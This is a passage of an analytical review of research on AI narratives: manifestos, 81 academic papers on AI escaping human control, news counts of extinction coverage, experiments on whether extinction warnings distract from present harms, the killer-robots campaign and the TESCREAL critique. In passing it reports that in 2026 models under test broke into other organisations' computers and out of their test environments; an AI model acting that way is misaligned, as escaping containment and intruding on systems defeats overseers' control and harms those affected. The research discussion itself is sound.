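| Social order and values | Laboratories neglect the danger, and everyone loses | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Elites hold too much power and should share it |
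| Science and technology | AI takes over discovery and leaves people behind | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and some systems should not exist |
| Human agency | A short time remains to build a worldwide "off switch" | Free markets are the only route to prosperity | Communities can organise and refuse |

They conclude that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, and that such narratives can narrow the range of policies officials consider. They would prefer governments to try policies on a small scale, measure the results and revise.

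The texts make this narrowing plausible, but they do not show it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers and leave that question to future interviews. The choice of manifestos also affects the result, because people write manifestos to persuade readers that the world faces a choice with only one good option. Three manifestos on another subject, such as farming, might have shown the same pattern. "Disaster will follow unless we act" is a conditional claim, so calling it deterministic is a loose use of the word.

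Evidence that a narrative narrowed policy debate would be that officials discussed fewer options after it spread than before. In the United States, the number of proposals grew. By the end of 2026, members of Congress had proposed audits, kill switches, liability, limits on the growth of AI's capabilities and a ban on superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev give a better example of narrowing, Biden's reporting threshold, which treated computing power as a measure of danger and so directed attention to the largest models instead of how people use smaller ones. But the executive order that set the threshold also covered workers, consumers and civil rights, so the threshold did not displace those subjects.

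### What 81 academic papers take for granted

Bareis and colleagues examined what academics assume when they describe AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and got 233 results. They cut these to 188 by removing duplicates, to 110 by reading the abstracts, and to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81.

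Many of the papers present AI as humanity's competitor and treat success in games and tests as a sign of general ability. A good number connect the loss of control with machines becoming conscious or self-aware, which they tend to assume will happen. Calculated probabilities are also common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another suggests that building systems around language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. The reviewers think such numbers make guesses look like measurements. They also found that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and political conditions that AI depends on.

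These criticisms of the papers are reasonable, but they apply less well to the documents that officials have read. *AI 2027* bases its forecasts partly on trends in computing power, and *AI 2040* is largely about who controls the chips. The calculating machine in Bostrom's 2002 paper and the indifferent one in Altman's 2015 blog post could both kill people without being conscious. The review excluded such writing because it was not peer-reviewed, although blogs and books dominate the debate. It also reports most of its findings in words such as "many", so readers cannot tell whether 20 or 50 of the 81 papers rely on machine consciousness.

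In the paper's introduction, Bareis and colleagues write that close ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vance helped move "the AI X-risk agenda into the center of US policymaking". They cite no source for this, and they did not select the 81 papers to test it. The claim is also hard to believe, because Vance dismissed worries about safety in his Paris speech. In his manifesto, Andreessen treats talk of existential risk as an obstacle to progress. If those ties affected policy, they more likely pushed it towards lighter regulation.

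### "Deep hype" and "wishful worries"

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI's promoters benefit from nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI means, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. On this account, uncertainty lets promoters promise abundance and warn of extinction at the same time without anyone being able to prove them wrong.

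The paper calls the warnings "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's term for "problems that it would be nice to have". A company that warns that its product could become all-powerful is also advertising it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that such worries overshadow present problems such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, and make technology leaders look like responsible guardians.

A worry is wishful only if the danger is remote, and it became harder to argue that the danger is remote in 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' computers. Quotations from executives cannot establish the claim about overshadowing, because that claim is about what the public and officials pay attention to.

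The paper is theoretical by its own description and gives no rule for choosing the statements it analyses. Some of them fit its argument badly. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and a forecast with a date is easier to check than the theory suggests. Checking it still requires an agreed definition of AGI, and the paper's argument is stronger on this point. It cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profit, which is very different from matching human intelligence.

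The theory is also difficult to test, because promises and warnings, and near and distant dates, all count as signs of deep hype. It is hard to see what an executive could say about AGI that would count against the theory. The paper also misdates the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May, when it came out almost eight weeks before the testimony. Readers who relied on that chronology might conclude that the hearing prompted the letter.

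### How often the news mentions extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most useful count of news coverage. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 that reported harms or risks and to sort them by type. An article could fall into several categories.

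| Type of risk | Example | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

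The existential category contains about 1,180 articles. If the articles that reported no harms also didn't mention existential risk, about 2.8% of all the AI articles mentioned it. Among articles that reported harms, 9.1% in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones.

GPT-4o made mistakes, so the figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified (its recall). In some categories, only 60-odd per cent of the cases it flagged were correct (its precision). The true share can be estimated as follows:

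true share ≈ reported share × precision ÷ recall

With a precision of 65% and a recall of 70%, the reported 7.24% would correspond to a true share of about 6.7%. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%, the true share would be about 8.7%. These rates are illustrative, but errors of this size would still leave existential risk far behind jobs, misinformation and privacy.

Extinction therefore did not dominate news coverage of AI's dangers in this period. But the average could hide a surge in the spring of 2023, since the sample begins eleven months before ChatGPT's release. The team could read only about a quarter of the eligible articles, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. A count also gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a short item on privacy.

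Other studies of the news cover a broader range of dangers than extinction. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. The measure counted words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", so it could include articles about fraud as well as articles about human extinction.

For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023, 31 of them by academics and 14 by politicians. They found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, even though extinction warnings were spreading internationally by 2023. This is mild evidence against the idea that the warnings displaced present harms from the debate, but the sample is small, and the category for long-term risks combined extinction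 with other hypothetical dangers.

### Parliaments and Congress

Researchers lack good counts of how often people mention extinction in parliaments and hearings. The largest study of parliaments, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers 1,514,950 speeches in 33 countries from 2023 to 2026, but it examines what politicians say about AI and work. Speeches on that subject became more common over the period, but in 2026 they still made up less than 1% of all speeches. Of the responses politicians proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% involved investing in AI or encouraging its use, and 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it. Politicians in these debates sound much more interested in promoting economic growth than worried about a catastrophe.

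The US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 followed a similar pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a close reading of the transcripts, found that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry. Broad claims about future benefits were central to their testimony, and senators largely accepted them. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of AI, told senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, a claim that a search for words about danger would miss.

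The post *What Washington Says About AGI* used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o to score them. Only about 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151. Of the 21 members the post lists, five worried only about losing a race to China. The author calls the scores noisy but checked the quotations in the post. A search after Coxon's resignation would probably find more.

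A weekly count of extinction language in news reports and hearings could show where it tends to appear first. If it regularly appeared in the news first, coverage might be setting the agenda, or senators might simply take longer than journalists to respond to the same event.

### A fourth position

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who belong to none of Oldenburg and Papyshev's three groups, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both took decades to change the world. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They also expect people to remain in control of it. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and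 misuse, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they want institutions to reform instead of defending the status quo.

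The 2025 essay also offers policymakers a narrative. Like the manifestos, it combines a description of AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. Its calmer tone may make it more persuasive to officials who distrust talk of doom, but its forecast could still be wrong. An official who accepts it will probably prepare less for a sudden loss of control, which would be a serious mistake if Kokotajlo's group is right about 2027. The prediction can be checked by comparing how fast AI's abilities improve with how fast hospitals, courts and firms change the way they work.

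## Experiments and interviews with the public and with campaigners

Counts of articles and speeches show how often a story about AI appears, but not how it affects its audience. Researchers can measure that effect by choosing at random who sees the story. If two large groups differ only in what they have just read, a clear difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the reading. Interviews can't isolate a cause this way, but they let people say where a fear or an image came from.

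### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

If the distraction hypothesis is true of ordinary readers, people who have just read about AI wiping out humanity should worry less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

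The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and the opening lines of their articles about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

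The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would have passed the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
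| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also made people more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

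Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly misses significance after the correction. The larger third experiment did not replicate it, and the published figures imply a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for that experiment, which excludes a fall that large. Still, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each rated one statement about immediate harm, whereas those in the third rated several. Either difference might have affected the results. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large drop in concern, but weaker evidence against a small one.

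In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that conclusion, because participants rated each danger separately and could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Working hours are limited, so more time on one danger can mean less on another. For example, an official might rate extinction and biased software at 8 out of 10 each, and divide ten hours a week between them in proportion. If a frightening report then raised the extinction rating to 10 and left bias at 8, a survey would find no distraction, but the time spent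 on bias would fall from 5 hours to about 4.4.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, makes the same distinction, concluding that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Some versions of the hypothesis do not involve the public's worries. In the version that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out premise by premise, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, gives technology executives a larger part in policy discussions and lets companies steer those discussions towards the future. A critic who holds this view can accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found, but needs other evidence to support it, such as the legislative record.

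Many people do claim, however, that these stories distract the public. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories of superintelligence might draw attention away from more pressing issues. One said that the vivid thought experiments in books like Bostrom's make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. It is plausible that the thought experiments have this effect, and the interviews with students described below support it. But the worry about distraction fits the experimental results poorly.

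### Which warnings people find compelling

Making people choose between dangers better reflects the limits on their attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

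With this design, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, a message that 700 people picked as the best of four and 1,050 picked as the worst would score −10%. These scores only compare the messages with each other, so one has to come last even if respondents find all 18 alarming.

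Of the six message themes, jobs did best on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was worst or second-worst among most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test used three messages per theme, a small sample of what could be said. One line about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" was so unpopular that it lowered the average for mental health. Without it, respondents picked the mental-health messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written warning about extinction might also have done better, although theme mattered more than message style across the whole test.

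Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on public policy, and they want the public to demand stricter rules on AI. They also regard extinction as a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. A bigger weakness is that people who pick a message in a survey may not act on it. In the team's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that concern to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most popular theme in the test may therefore lead to fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

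Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor showing of existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to their having nothing in their own lives to compare it with. The message test did not examine either explanation. They accept that *The Day After*, a film about nuclear annihilation, mobilised people in 1983, but say that viewers then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about losing control of AI may have become more persuasive since July 2026, when companies disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments. Repeating the survey could test this.

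If warnings of extinction move voters less than warnings about jobs do, as this result suggests, pressure from voters probably does not explain the clauses on loss of control in Biden's order and California's law. Advisers, scientists and company staff more likely brought the existential-risk narrative to governments.

### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, wants an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Critics say its name exploits fears from Hollywood. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on such weapons, was struck by "how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons" (quoted by the think tank ICDS, 2018). He wondered how the debate would have gone if James Cameron had never made the films.

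The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminding people of science fiction films and series changes their views on autonomous weapons. In their 2018 study, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, which they summarise for the website Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had the films in mind when asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

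Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is about six points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. But Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), also by Carpenter, reports similar results from a 2013 national survey, in which neither having seen *The Terminator* nor being reminded of it changed Americans' support for autonomous weapons. Most opponents who explained their answer gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and accountability for mistakes. On her blog, Carpenter adds that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or neutral words.

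People who had seen the most science fiction were the exception in the 2018 study. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter conclude that shaping someone's views takes deep immersion in the genre, not just a passing acquaintance with the *Terminator* image. This makes sense, since the questions could only remind people of stories they already knew, and fans know dozens.

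The link between viewing and opposition could also arise because people who are uneasy about machines seek out films about them. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder's effect on fans is better evidence that fiction plays some part. The summary describes this effect as strong but does not give its size. If fans made up a tenth of the sample, only about 50 would have received the reminder and about 50 would not, and the margin of error on the difference would be close to 20 percentage points. Findings about such small groups often fail to replicate.

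Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed them at campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*. Her 2014 article recounts much of the campaign's history. Journalists were already comparing military robots to the Terminator in 2007. When a committee of worried scientists and philosophers later asked humanitarian disarmament groups for help, the groups declined because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style fears. The campaign began six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

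In this case fiction seems to have kept a danger off the agenda, the reverse of what critics of the campaign allege. This is some of the most direct evidence that fiction influenced an organisation's decision, because those who made it gave fiction as the reason. They may also have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of staff, and found the fear of ridicule easier to talk about.

Once the groups had decided to campaign, they adopted the label "killer robots", which journalists and critics were already using. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained the choice with a lesson from a *Game of Thrones* character, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He thought campaigners should mention science fiction once, to get it out of the way, and then talk about the real world. The groups gave the campaign a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham. They used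 "killer robots" in press releases, but spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" in meetings with governments and military lawyers.

According to Carpenter's article in Good Authority, no campaigner mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop in debate at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. The speakers who brought up science fiction wanted to portray the campaign's arguments as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Carpenter wrote the article to defend the campaigners, but delegates from 87 countries attended, so a false account would have been easy to expose.

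She also thinks the name affected press coverage. Together with the surveys, this suggests that science fiction helped the campaign get noticed and affected how both sides argued, but had little to do with most Americans' dislike of the weapons.

### Dystopian fiction and political violence

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found that fiction did change opinions. They ran three experiments with 272 adults and about 700 students. Some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which people rebel against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. Everyone then used a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable") to rate several ways of acting against a government seen as unjust.

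| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damage to property | 28 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

These are averages for all three experiments combined. The story made violence seem more acceptable, but the average rating stayed well towards the "never" end of the scale. The rise from 20 to 27 is a change in that average, not in the percentage of people who support rebellion. *Divergent*, another dystopian series, had a similar effect in the first experiment.

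The other two experiments tested rival explanations. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no dystopian politics, had no significant effect, so violence alone was not enough. Real news reports and footage of protests in Thailand also had little effect. In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris conclude that fiction is sometimes more powerful than news.

The evidence for that comparison is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. In the third experiment, the *Hunger Games* group scored 5 points higher on armed rebellion than people who saw nothing. That difference was not significant, even though Jones and Paris used a lenient test that looks only for increases. The 6-point gap between fiction and news also fell short of the usual threshold for significance, although the gap on violent protest passed it.

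The stories did not make people more cynical. Average trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 among those who saw *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those who saw nothing, a difference well within chance. These experiments do not support the idea, which commentators often assume, that dark fiction makes audiences distrustful and passive. The experiments also did not involve AI, so they can show that fiction can shift a political judgement, but not that films about machines do so.

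### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter, who distinguish imagination from expectation, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, and asked the other 30 the same questions between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would happen.

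Students readily described bad futures, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, often by naming a film. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Of the eight who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven mentioned it anyway.

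The students described good futures more briefly and vaguely than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare or less housework, and several described smart homes and robot helpers similar to products already on sale. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful science fiction. They use the term "AI futures imagination gap" to mean that people can describe bad futures with AI in far more detail than good ones because their culture gives them more stories about the bad ones.

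But few of the students expected the bad futures to come true. They typically thought that films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it completely unrealistic. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more hopeful about AI.

Many students in the second set of interviews had used ChatGPT or similar tools. This group relied less on films than the first and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some of the change may be due to interviewing different students, but using the technology is a likely cause. The finding also fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments from 2024, when immediate harms were already people's main concern.

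The gap is convincing as a description of these students, but its cause is less certain. A robot uprising has a beginning, enemies and a climax, whereas a good future may consist mostly of things not going wrong, which is hard to describe with or without films. One test would be to ask the same students to imagine good and bad futures for medicine or farming, which have few famous dystopias. If the gap were just as wide for those subjects, films about AI would explain little of it.

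Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically because people who can't describe a future they want will find it hard to demand one. They suggest "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. The interviews did not test whether students with richer hopes are more active in politics, or whether backcasting would make students more active.

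### Why images spread more easily than opinions

Science fiction comes up almost everywhere in the interviews, but reminding people of it in the killer-robots experiment changed hardly anyone's mind. These results are compatible because people can picture a film without believing it. Someone who thinks of *The Matrix* when an interviewer asks them to describe a bad future can set the film aside when asked about autonomous weapons, and think about who would be responsible for a mistake.

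The experiments also differ in how much people saw and in how closely the questions matched it.

| What people saw | Question | Match | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on AI catastrophe | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Close | A rise of about a quarter of a point out of 5 |
| Headlines on AI catastrophe | How bad would present harms be? | Distant | No consistent change |
| Extract and scenes about a rebellion | Can armed rebellion be right? | Close | A rise of 7 points out of 100 |
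| Extract and scenes about a rebellion | Can you trust politicians? | Distant | None |
| A list of films, or the words "killer robots" | What do you think of autonomous weapons? | Fairly close | None, except among heavy viewers |

People changed their answers when they had seen something substantial and the question was about what it depicted. A two-word label or a list of titles was not enough to change them. In one experiment, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, but worry about other subjects did not consistently rise or fall. Three sets of experiments are limited evidence, but they suggest that a scenario like *AI 2027* would affect its readers' views on losing control of AI much more than their views on biased hiring software.

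Reminders of the films may also have had so little effect because most people in both halves of the sample probably knew of the Terminator already. By 2018 it had been part of American popular culture for more than thirty years. The experiment could measure only the effect of a further reminder. If decades of films had already made both halves equally wary of armed machines, the experiment would not have detected it. Scharre's question therefore remains open. The moral reasons that people gave count somewhat against such a hidden influence, but people do not always know where their intuitions come from.

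### Testing people who make decisions

Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines, which takes a minute or two, and measured the effect immediately. An official who deals with AI may hear warnings every week for years. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or the official could stop noticing the warnings.

Some newer studies use stronger treatments. In a June 2026 experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions, read a packet of articles and answered again. The researchers included a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks to check that a single reading session could shift views at all, which makes a null result elsewhere in the experiment easier to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after a Harvard book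 talk on 11 March 2026. A talk is a much fuller treatment than a headline, but people who choose to attend one on human extinction are unusual. Without a similar group that missed the talk, it is also hard to separate the talk's effect from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

All of these studies are about the public, students or campaigners. None tests legislators, regulators or executives, who know more about AI than most survey participants and have less time to spare. A study of legislators is feasible in the United States, which has about 7,400 of them at state level. Researchers could invite them to a one-hour briefing on AI and assign those who accept at random to one of four versions:

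- a scenario in which people lose control of AI
- a plain memo with the same facts and arguments but no story
- a briefing on present harms such as fraud and discrimination
- a briefing on an unrelated technology

Over the following year, the researchers would count the bills each legislator sponsored, the questions they asked in hearings and the meetings they held, and sort these by subject. Comparing legislators who read the scenario with those who read the memo would show what the story adds to the argument. Comparing them with those who read the unrelated briefing would test the distraction hypothesis on legislators' work. If the scenario's readers did more about loss of control and less about discrimination than the briefing's readers, the warnings would be taking time from work on present harms, whatever the legislators said about their concerns.

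The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose that 10% of legislators would normally act on loss of control in a given year, and that the scenario raises this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about:

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680 people

A study with four groups would need over 2,700 legislators, more than a third of all state legislators. Legislators also talk to their colleagues, so the scenario could influence people who had received a different briefing. Including legislative staff would make recruitment easier, and staff often decide what a legislator reads. The same study in Congress, which has 535 members, could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 10% to about 22%.

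The leading AI companies have too few chief executives for any experiment. Dated private messages, like the emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2015, are better evidence about these executives than a survey could be.

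## The argument that the narratives serve an ideology

In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, offer an explanation for why people came to think AGI was worth building. They argue that seven connected movements gave the industry both its goal and its fears. The movements' initials spell TESCREAL, a word Torres had explained to general readers in June 2023 in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

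The argument has four steps:

1. The seven movements share founders, members and institutions, so they form a single bundle.
2. Their aims have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
3. People in the bundle started, funded and staffed much of the effort to build AGI.
4. The bundle therefore explains why the industry pursues AGI.

According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Gebru and Torres, draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on organisations and their money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources can show who knew whom and what prominent people believed, but not how common the beliefs are among the people who build AI.

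### Seven movements or one?

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The Extropians, active from the late 1980s, were the first organised transhumanists. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion to transform the world, and modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. Rationalists, who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong from 2009, try to improve how people reason. The last two on the list are effective altruism and longtermism.

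The leading figures certainly overlap. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel all took part in the early Extropian movement. Goertzel also gave "artificial general intelligence" its name and wrote *The Cosmist Manifesto*. William MacAskill helped found effective altruism and then became a leading longtermist.

Who else belongs is less clear, because Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the Truthdig article. Near the start, it is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, which would be at least four of the seven movements. Later, it is anyone linked to more than one. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so an effective altruist who cares about future generations meets the looser definition without believing in mind uploading or space settlement. Torres needs the bundle to be both large and united, but it is large only under the looser definition and united only under the stricter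 one.

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. It complains that Torres treats people who believe one of these ideas as if they believed all the rest. Brennan concedes that people in Silicon Valley who seem to disagree about everything often share unspoken assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars, just as Republicans and Democrats would look much the same to a medieval peasant. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* defends the word by imagining a party guest who moves in one conversation from AI that designs its own successors to colonising the universe at close to the speed of light.

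The acronym therefore describes a real social network and a set of ideas that many of its best-known members share, but it does not reliably describe what an ordinary effective altruist believes.

### The link to eugenics

Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres see today's movements as part of a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to "improve" people within a single generation.

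Critics also point to Bostrom's attitudes. In 1996 he sent the Extropians' mailing list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, though Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Torres also quotes a passage on "dysgenic" pressures from Bostrom's 2002 paper. The passage considers whether less intellectually talented people might have more children and so change the species. Torres does not quote what follows, where Bostrom notes that IQ scores had been rising and expects other developments to make the issue moot.

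Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, which leaves a gap of about thirty years in the line of descent. To show that Huxley's eugenics shaped the movement, a historian would need to find his ideas, and not only his word, in the Extropians' writing.

Even an unbroken line of influence from eugenics to AGI would not show that AGI is a bad goal. That inference would commit the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its origin. Francis Galton, with whom Gebru and Torres begin their history of eugenics, also pioneered statistical regression, which medical researchers use without endorsing his eugenics. If origins could discredit the industry's beliefs, they could also discredit the critics' beliefs. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the genealogical method to the critics, and traces their talk of AI "millenarianism" to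 twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian ideas of progress towards a golden age.

Besides tracing the ancestry of these ideas, Gebru and Torres claim that racism, sexism and a preoccupation with IQ remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups. If this is true, it matters regardless of what Huxley thought. Offensive remarks by a few famous men cannot show that an attitude is widespread, but a survey comparing engineers at AGI companies with engineers elsewhere could.

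### From a belief to an industry

The argument is strongest on the origins of the first AGI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy programmer who later helped found the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Musk has called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI shut down, so the remark is not careful history. But it is consistent with Altman's 2015 blog post, which borrowed much of its reasoning from Bostrom.

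The industry might have been interested in AGI even without these movements. The scientists who named the field of artificial intelligence in 1955 hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, some thirty years before the Extropians organised. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory with no obvious ties to Californian mailing lists, also says it is pursuing AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and a company could want such systems without knowing anything about transhumanism.

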